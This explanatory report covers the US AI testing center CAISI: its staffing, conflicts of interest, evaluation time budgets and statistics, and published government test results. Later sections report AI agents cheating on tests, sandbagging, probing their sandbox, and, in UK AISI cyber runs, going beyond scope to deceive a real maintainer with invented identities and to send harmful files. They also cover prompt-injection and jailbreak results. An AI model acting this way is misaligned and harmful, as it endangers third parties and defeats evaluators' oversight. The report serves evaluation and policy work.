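Even so, two sources familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was continuing its tests and research as usual. The turnover probably does more harm to work that needs a director's authority, such as persuading a reluctant company to hand over a model or asking Congress for money. An acting director can do these things, but Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and people who deal with him have little reason to think he will still be in charge of the center in a year.

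### Hiring from the companies under test

Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, Tom's Hardware reported, which addressed the usual financial objection to such an appointment. The White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over the company's refusal to loosen safeguards on military uses of its models, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company.

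Industry experience has not disqualified everyone from working at the center. Paul Christiano once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Biden administration made him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024 and put him in charge of evaluating models, according to *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024). He still held the post in July 2026, under a new administration that had changed much else about the center. This suggests that Burns's problem was more the company he came from than a general rule against hiring from developers.

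Even a fair-minded government would have to worry about bias in testers hired from AI companies. The people best at getting the most out of a frontier model have usually learned how at a company that builds them. They know which tools help a model on a long task, and they can recognize a suspiciously low score. But they may be too lenient if they have friends at the company whose model they are testing or hope to work there again, and too harsh if they came from a rival.

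Selling shares removes only the most direct financial interest. The center can also bar employees from working on their former company's models, which is sensible but can leave a small team short of qualified testers. If three people can run a particular hacking test and two of them came from Anthropic, only one can run it on Anthropic's next model. The rule would have little effect if ten people could run the test.

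The tours of duty that Kratsios proposed would bring in people with recent experience, which matters because methods in the field go out of date quickly. They would also increase the number of testers who expect to return to the industry soon. A rule that made them wait a year before joining a company whose models they had tested would reduce the temptation to go easy on it, but it would also make the job less attractive. Having a second person from a different background repeat the scoring is a safeguard with fewer drawbacks.

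With these precautions, hiring from the companies is better than refusing to do so. A center without such people would have to ask developers how to test their own models, which would make it less independent of them. Burns's removal probably makes this kind of hiring harder, because candidates will know that he gave up his shares, moved house and lost the job within a week.

### Borrowed staff and DualChem

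The center can get help from people it doesn't employ. In late 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to join as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits, as well as through ordinary federal jobs. The Applied Systems team also takes part in a National Academies fellowship program, which has application rounds in February and August. Other agencies can lend employees, called detailees, and the TRAINS Taskforce already brings in national security specialists to help with tests. The center can also use contractors for work such as building software. There is no public count of these outside contributors.

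The center also gets help through research agreements with companies. DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI published in October 2026, came from a cooperative research and development agreement. Such agreements suit a center with much more expertise than money, because they allow a federal laboratory to contribute staff time, equipment and knowledge but not to pay its partner.

The questions cover several areas, including designing molecules, procedures for making them and managing information. According to FedScoop, Scale wanted something different from existing tests, which had concentrated on openly harmful requests that a model can recognize and refuse fairly easily. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, so a model has to weigh the possible harm of an answer against its usefulness.

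The models' judgments of a question's danger often differed considerably from those of experts. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected the models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often when it carried low risk and high benefit. "We actually don't see this dependency," she said. This result is more useful to a government than the accuracy scores because it points to a specific weakness in the models' safeguards that developers could try to fix.

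Sehwag said the researchers also wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but a set of questions can't measure that directly. The accuracy scores are hard to interpret without knowing how a trained chemist or a student with a search engine would do on the same questions.

Scale makes the test and produced the first results. It builds testing systems for private customers as well as governments, and some of those customers may be developers whose models it scores. Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government has to analyze the findings and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, which would bring Scale more business. The center could protect itself by checking a sample of the questions and rerunning some of the models itself. It should also make sure it can keep using the questions if the partnership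 ends.

The partnership was also slow. Scale and the center announced it in February 2025, about 20 months before DualChem came out. A benchmark can be reused, so this delay isn't repeated for every new model. But a partner that needs more than a year and a half to deliver its first test can't help much when a developer offers a model with an unfamiliar ability and plans to release it next month.

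### Is the center too small?

People who disagree about much else in AI policy agree that CAISI needs more capacity. Kratsios told the House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to make it permanent, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, was also open to a larger sum. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, said the center had the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the center, according to the Associated Press.

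Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is suggestive, but developers write the system cards, and CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified form. The UK institute's larger staff is one plausible explanation for the difference.

The government already employs many of the specialists the center lacks, which is the case against making it much larger. The NSA has hackers with clearances and secure rooms for them to work in. The Department of Energy has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI into Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with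 testing for safety. If these agencies lend their people and facilities, a small civilian team could organize the tests and leave the most sensitive parts to them, which would be less wasteful than duplicating the NSA's capabilities at CAISI.

Using specialists from other agencies works best for testing that resembles the agencies' existing work. An NSA specialist can judge whether a model's attack would succeed against a real network, and a weapons chemist can spot the one step in an answer that matters. Getting a frontier model to perform at its best is a different skill, and the agencies and CAISI have to recruit for it from the same small group of people. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so the agencies may need its engineers at least as much as it needs their specialists.

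Existing government laboratories don't fill that gap either, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. It has extensive AI expertise, but it works on defense applications rather than the broad evaluation of frontier models. NIST sponsors a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, but that center focuses on cybersecurity.

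Borrowed specialists also have duties at their own agencies. If a new model turned out to be unusually good at breaking into networks, the NSA would want its best people defending government systems just when CAISI needed them for testing. CAISI can reasonably rely on other agencies for clearances, secure rooms and knowledge of weapons, but it needs enough engineers of its own to test two or three models at once. After computing costs, $10 million a year leaves little money to pay them.

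## Planning a test that fits the time available

A small team that receives a model a few weeks before its release cannot test it for everything, so the team has to decide early what to leave out. More computers would speed up some of the work, such as running the tasks, but they would help much less with finding out why the model failed a task, which usually takes a person's time.

### Setting up

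The team first chooses which risks to test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behavior. Each needs its own tasks and specialists. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's testing institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time to begin with the decision they want to inform. They should know who will make it and which results would change the next step. INESIA also recommends starting with light tests, which quickly show where deeper testing is worthwhile.

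A light test suits a short window, but it can miss an ability that takes a lot of work to bring out. A team short of time will probably rerun its existing tests. Those cover the dangers people worried about in the last generation of models, so the team may miss a new ability because nobody had time to write tasks for it.

Next, engineers connect the model to their testing software, which sends it each task, runs the commands the model returns and records everything. Developers use different formats for these commands and set different limits on how much text a model can take in. A mismatch can distort results without causing a crash. For example, if the software cuts off long files, the model may fail a task because it never received the second half of the instructions. An engineer with a week would probably find the fault, but a team with only a day may record the failure as a lack of ability.

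The team also has to check that its test setup works. It can submit a known solution to each task to confirm that the scoring software accepts it. It can also rerun an older model whose score it knows, because a very different score suggests that the setup has changed. If the team skips these checks, one broken task can lower every model's score without anyone noticing.

The test equipment must also keep the model contained. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident in early August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It was ready to resume most of its testing around October 1, after tightening its control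 of internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing its test design. This took about eight weeks, longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for a whole review.

OpenAI reported that a misconfigured environment gave models internet access during hacking exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had meant to keep the exercises offline. Checking the network before the first run would probably have caught the error.

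### Running the tasks

Elicitation is slow because testers work by trial and error. They run a few tasks, read the failures, change the instructions or tools, and try again. In guidance completed in July 2026, an international network of government institutes recommends repeating this cycle to get the best measure of a model's performance, according to AISI. A team with time for only one cycle learns how the model performs with the tools that suited an earlier model.

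A low cap on the computing an agent can use in each attempt makes a test faster and cheaper, but it can also make a capable model look weak. UK AISI reports that standard evaluations set such caps, and that raising them changes the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve.

Once the setup is settled, the team runs every task several times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, three attempts will all fail about 73% of the time, while ten will all fail about 35% of the time. A team that cuts the number of attempts from ten to three is much more likely to conclude that the model can't do the task, although a patient attacker could keep trying.

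However, extra attempts are a poor substitute for extra tasks. If a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error for its average score on those tasks is at most about three percentage points in either direction. The margin can reach ten points if the team wants to predict how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, because it has sampled only 100 of them. A team short of time should usually drop attempts first if it wants a reliable average, and tasks first if it wants to know whether the model can ever do something rare and dangerous.

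### Making sense of the results

Each attempt leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote, which commands it gave and what happened. Scoring software can detect whether an attempt succeeded, but testers often have to read the transcript to learn how. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same month, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal tests had exploited weaknesses in the test environment and retrieved the answers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Software that checks only the final answer could count such an attempt as a success, and a team with no time to read transcripts would not notice the cheating.

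The team then compares the results with those of earlier models and of people. A score of 40% means little until readers know, for example, that the previous model scored 25% with the same tools and computing allowance, and that the hardest task the new model solved takes a professional eight hours. Under the international guidance, evaluators should keep the model's settings and the scoring criteria comparable. Testers who improve their tools for the new model therefore have to rerun the old one with the same improvements, which roughly doubles the computing. Human baselines take even longer, because the team has to recruit and pay specialists and wait for them to finish the tasks. A rushed team will often skip these baselines, which leaves its scores as hard to interpret as DualChem's.

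Finally, the team writes its report. INESIA recommends that evaluators state the limitations of their tests, and a short test has more of them. The team has to record which tasks broke, how much elicitation it did and which abilities it never tested. If the report is due on the day the last run finishes, these details are easy to leave out, and officials may mistake a quick test for a thorough one.

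### A worked time budget

In a hypothetical test, a team gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and allows three hours per attempt. That comes to 1,000 attempts and 3,000 hours of run time. On 50 machines in parallel, the runs take 60 hours, so a test that starts on Monday morning ends on Wednesday evening.

Reading all 1,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person and two weeks for three. Finishing in two and a half working days would take 12 or 13 readers, more than a small institute could spare for one model.

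Readers can start while later runs are still going, so the finishing date depends on the slower of the two jobs. In this example, reading is slower by a wide margin. Doubling the number of machines to 100 would cut running time by 30 hours but would not speed up the reading. With three readers, computing would be the slower job only if the team had eight machines or fewer.

Even this budget is optimistic, because it covers a single run in which everything works. If the team spends one week connecting and checking the model and another on elicitation, three readers will finish the transcripts around day 29. That leaves about a day to write the report, even if the developer grants the full 30 days in the executive order. If a higher computing cap lets each attempt run for nine hours, the runs take seven and a half days on the same 50 machines. The transcripts also get longer, and if reading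 time grows in proportion, it rises to 750 hours.

The team can save time by reading only a sample. If it picks 200 of the 1,000 transcripts at random, the reading takes 50 hours. Three people can finish that in about two working days, so the 60 hours of computing would take longer than the reading. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal a common fault, such as a tool that breaks in a third of the runs, but the team can easily miss something rare. If a model did something alarming in ten of the 1,000 attempts, the team would miss all ten about 11% of the time. If it happened in only three, the team would miss them all about half the time.

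Some of the most important events are much rarer than that. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs in 2026 and found three instances in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. At 15 minutes per run, one person would need more than 17 years to read all the records. No institute could do that by hand, so software has to do at least the initial review.

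UK AISI has published two open-source tools for this kind of work. Inspect Scout analyzes transcripts, and Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. If an automated reader flags 100 of the 1,000 transcripts, and staff read those and a random 50 of the other 900, they need less than 38 hours instead of 250.

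This saves a lot of reading time, but the team now depends on the automated reader to catch problems. Even if staff find nothing wrong in the 50 unflagged transcripts they read, up to about 6% of the 900, or roughly 50 transcripts, could still contain problems. The automated reader may also share the weaknesses of the model under test, especially if both come from the same developer, and it may miss kinds of misbehavior it wasn't told to look for. Even so, most teams would do better with an automated first pass and some human checking than with a small random sample alone.

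A team can also produce fewer transcripts. UK AISI's optstop tool keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. Skipping 400 of its 1,000 attempts this way would save a team 24 hours of running time on the 50 machines and 100 hours of reading. Any rule for stopping early needs care, though, because a task can look settled after five straight failures, and a model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail five attempts in a row in 59% of cases.

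### How much time testers have had

Public accounts of government tests in 2025 and 2026 contain little information about timing. The table covers six models for which a press report, a developer or an institute has described early access or the lack of it.

| Model | Tester | Days of access before release | Version tested | Safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI; results published November 2025 | Unknown | Pre-release snapshot | Unknown | AISI |
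| Mythos 5 | UK AISI; incident disclosed August 2026 | Unknown | A version that the public cannot use | Unknown | The Indian Express |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI; incident disclosed August 2026 | Unknown | A version that the public cannot use | Cyber classifiers off | The Indian Express, OpenAI |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | U.S. officials, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Forlini |
| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI had no access | None | None | Not applicable | ITPro |
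| Gemini 4 Argon | UK AISI; testing under way by October 12, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The Indian Express |

The only known length of access is zero, for Mythos 5.1. UK AISI said in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to that model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The same article quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, as saying the institute was conducting "rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He may well be right, but he gave no start date or length of access.

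UK AISI acknowledged in a report on an Anthropic model that limited time and resources had constrained the evaluations, according to Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. That warning is useful, but readers could do more with the date access first worked, the name of the checkpoint, and a list of which safeguards were off. None of these would reveal much about how the model works or what the test questions were.

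### How a rushed result can mislead

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. Weak elicitation sets that bound too low, and testers can often see signs of it in their own data. Many attempts may end at the time limit or with a tool error, or the new model may fail tasks that its predecessor solved reliably. The clearest sign is a score that is still rising when the computing allowance runs out. If a model solves 30% of the tasks within one hour, 38% within two and 45% within three, the team has little reason to think 45% is its ceiling. The team should report the whole curve to show that the score was still rising.

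Developers can also change a model after testing ends. The released version may be more or less capable, and the original results will not show the difference, so the team has to rerun some of its tasks on that version with the same settings. Rerunning 20 tasks ten times each takes only 12 hours on 50 machines, but a gap of less than about ten points between the two scores could be due to chance. Rerunning all 100 tasks takes 60 hours and lowers that threshold to below five points.

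This comparison works only if both runs use the same safeguards. A public version might score lower because a filter blocked its answers, even if the underlying model had not changed. Narayan said the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that UK AISI tested are not available to the public, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests on the same versions. The institute would need the developers' help to make a fair comparison.

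Some models may behave differently when they recognize a test. A model might refuse a harmful request because the setting looks artificial, or it might perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Agents can also learn a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

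Testers can count how many times models remark in transcripts that a task looks like a test, but this gives only a rough idea of how often models recognize one. A better check is to build two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one realistic, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it follows the rules only in the artificial version, the results from that version are misleading about how it will behave in use. However, hurried teams often leave out the realistic version because it takes longer to build.

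A model can also score well because the test items, or close copies of them, were in its training data. The usual sign is a much higher score on published questions than on unpublished ones of similar difficulty. Testers may also find correct answers with no working shown, or see the score fall sharply when they change the names and numbers in a question. A team without its own questions is especially likely to be misled by such scores, because it can run only published benchmarks on the first day.

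### What to prepare before a model arrives

An institute can do much of the slow work before it knows which model is coming. The software that runs the tasks, often called a harness, can be reused for each new model. UK AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open source in 2024. In June 2026 it followed with an Engineering Playbook that makes parts of the rest of its system public. AISI describes five layers that other evaluators can use as a reference design for their own platforms. A team with such a system still has to connect each new model and check the equipment, but it doesn't have to write the software during the testing window.

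A harness is easier to reuse than the tests themselves. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October 6, notes that many parts of an evaluation are specific to one application. A tool that records commands will work for both hacking and chemistry tests, but a chemist still has to judge whether a chemical procedure would succeed. Institutes can at least collect those judgments and the human baselines early, then reuse them for the next model.

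Held-out questions, which testers never publish, also need preparation. In July 2026, NIST began a program built around them, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its data sequestered so that developers cannot see it or train on it. According to the program's road map (NIST, 2026), outside organizations can provide an original dataset and a task and receive measurements of how leading models perform on it, or they can submit a model and learn how it compares with its rivals on the same data. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

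AITE is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model. In the first tasks, models analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The road map has four phases without fixed dates, and NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests and fully automate the process. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against assuming that a model's results on these few tasks will carry over to new ones.

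The program would not yet help much with a dangerous model that is three weeks from release. None of the first three tests measures hacking or weapons knowledge. NIST takes models in the order they arrive, "as capacity allows", so an urgent one could wait behind a university project. The public leaderboard might also put off a company that wants to keep its next model secret, even though NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material. The design is still worth copying. A testing institute could keep a sequestered set of hacking and biology tasks ready to run, test the models closest to release first and hold back the results until launch.

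Held-out questions may not stay secret, especially if the model runs on the developer's computers. An institute therefore needs a supply of new questions and a plan for retiring old ones. It should keep some old questions for a while to compare new models with their predecessors.

Testers can also prepare better if they have standing access to the developer's systems. They could connect each new checkpoint as it appears and have their tools working long before anyone set a release date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, goes further and recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They would continuously assess how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would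 publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

UK AISI similarly says that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which the institute published on October 12, 2026, also says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. The guidance sets out the technical practices that the institute considers most urgent and says that they could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose them on developers.

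If the institute is right about the timing, a test shortly before release can come too late even when the testers have plenty of days to run it. The company may already have used the model for months to write code or run experiments on its own network, and an evaluation window counted back from public release leaves out that period. Standing access would help, but it would require staff all year round, including people to read transcripts from checkpoints that the developer may never release. An institute with three qualified readers would have to decide how many to keep inside one company while other companies' models still needed testing.

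## What government tests have found

Most of the results governments have published concern hacking. UK AISI has reported in detail on several American models. CAISI's reports on particular models since 2025 have been about Chinese ones, with American models for comparison.

### Joint tests in 2024

In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models together. Their first two joint reports covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which both teams had received before release. AISI dates the reports to November 19 and December 18, 2024, which is 28 days after Anthropic released its model and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. The next joint report on a named model in AISI's list came 19 months later and covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

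### Chinese models

CAISI can test Chinese models only after their release. In its first report on them, published on September 30, 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The newest DeepSeek model, V3.1, had been out for about 40 days. The gap between the American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.

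The differences in security were larger. CAISI tried to divert agents from the user's task with malicious instructions, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

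Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support a narrower claim, because the risk depends on how a company uses the model. Hijacking is a much greater risk for a company whose agent reads strangers' email than for one that uses the model offline to sort its own files.

CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking on December 12, 2025, 36 days after Moonshot released the model. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The hacking scores were more mixed than that judgment, since both models solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, but Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and V3.1 only 36.7%. In CAISI's censorship test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party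 talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

CAISI (2026) reported on May 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The eight-month figure comes from item response theory, a method statisticians developed for school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5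 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's overall lag combines uneven results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one set of mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, but scored only 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and different weights would change the estimated lag.

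CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the American models most on a hacking benchmark and on two sets of tasks that are not public, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles. This pattern would be expected if DeepSeek had trained on published questions, but it could also arise because the public sets are too easy. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, every model in the comparison scored between 87% and 96%, which leaves little room for differences.

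Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, but it includes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have published it at least 31 days after the release. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai had claimed that the model was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.8 about 61%.

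GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks, which involved turning a software flaw into a working attack but did not state a malicious purpose. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its refusals, so even consistent refusals on this test would offer limited protection.

The institutes were much quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the release and four days before the weights were due. However, this quick assessment was narrow. The way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of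 41 tasks. The most serious outcome in these tasks lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it in none of them, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

Chinese models may be catching up in hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro also covers mathematics, science and other subjects, so both estimates can be right.

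### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before deployment. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and the institute published its results within about two weeks.

The main test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

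Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through to reach the machinery, so the result does not show whether it could attack the machinery itself.

Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defenses. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so a higher limit might have raised its score.

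The institute soon received a newer checkpoint of the same model and published the results on May 13 (date inferred from Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI warned in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that later versions of a model can noticeably change the institute's estimates without any new release.

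The same post estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is hard to measure by how much because the suite has only six tasks longer than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the institute had no tasks hard enough to find the model's limit.

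Some sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Scores in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report partly support this. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of one set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

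### How much ten attempts can show

Going from three successes in ten to six looks like a doubling of ability, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. The Wilson method gives a range of true success rates that fit an observed result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in ten, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. With six in ten, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%.

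| Model on The Last Ones | Completed attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Highest rate reported by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap for half their length. If two equally good checkpoints made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would split those successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

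Ten attempts are enough to detect larger differences. Kimi K3 succeeded once and the best model seven times, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally capable. The institute also records how many steps each attempt completed. Kimi averaged 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

The newer Mythos checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than the change from three to six, because no model had completed that network before. A single genuine success is enough to show a government that an attack is possible, so ten attempts are a good test of that, but they are too few to rank similar models reliably.

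The intervals also apply only to The Last Ones, and another network might suit a different model better.

### Unsanctioned actions in July 2026

UK AISI's most widely reported finding of the summer came from an accident. Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, it ran seven models on an old simulated network and a new one to compare the two networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

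In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left instructions that other AI systems might follow. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, although it said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. Scientific American notes that the agents used internet access the institute had given them and did not break out of its sandboxes.

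Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its runs, or 21%, and Sol in one, or 3%. These are not stable rates for the two models, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

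The institute's own errors contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had all the instructions they needed. OpenAI also says that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. However, the institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

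It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. UK AISI said its analysis gave "a mixed picture". An agent that believed the maintainer was part of the exercise would be a different problem from one that knew the maintainer was real, though the maintainer would have received the same messages in both cases.

These runs took place after both companies had released the models, but with filters turned off that are on in the public versions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on August 4 that the institute had disclosed the incident that day, a week after discovering it.

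### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI then looked for the same behavior deliberately. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. This time the internet was simulated, so the model could not harm anyone, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets elsewhere.

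The article does not give the number of runs. If GPT-6 Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that produces both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The Wilson intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. These do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, unlike the difference between the two Mythos checkpoints. More runs would strengthen the evidence.

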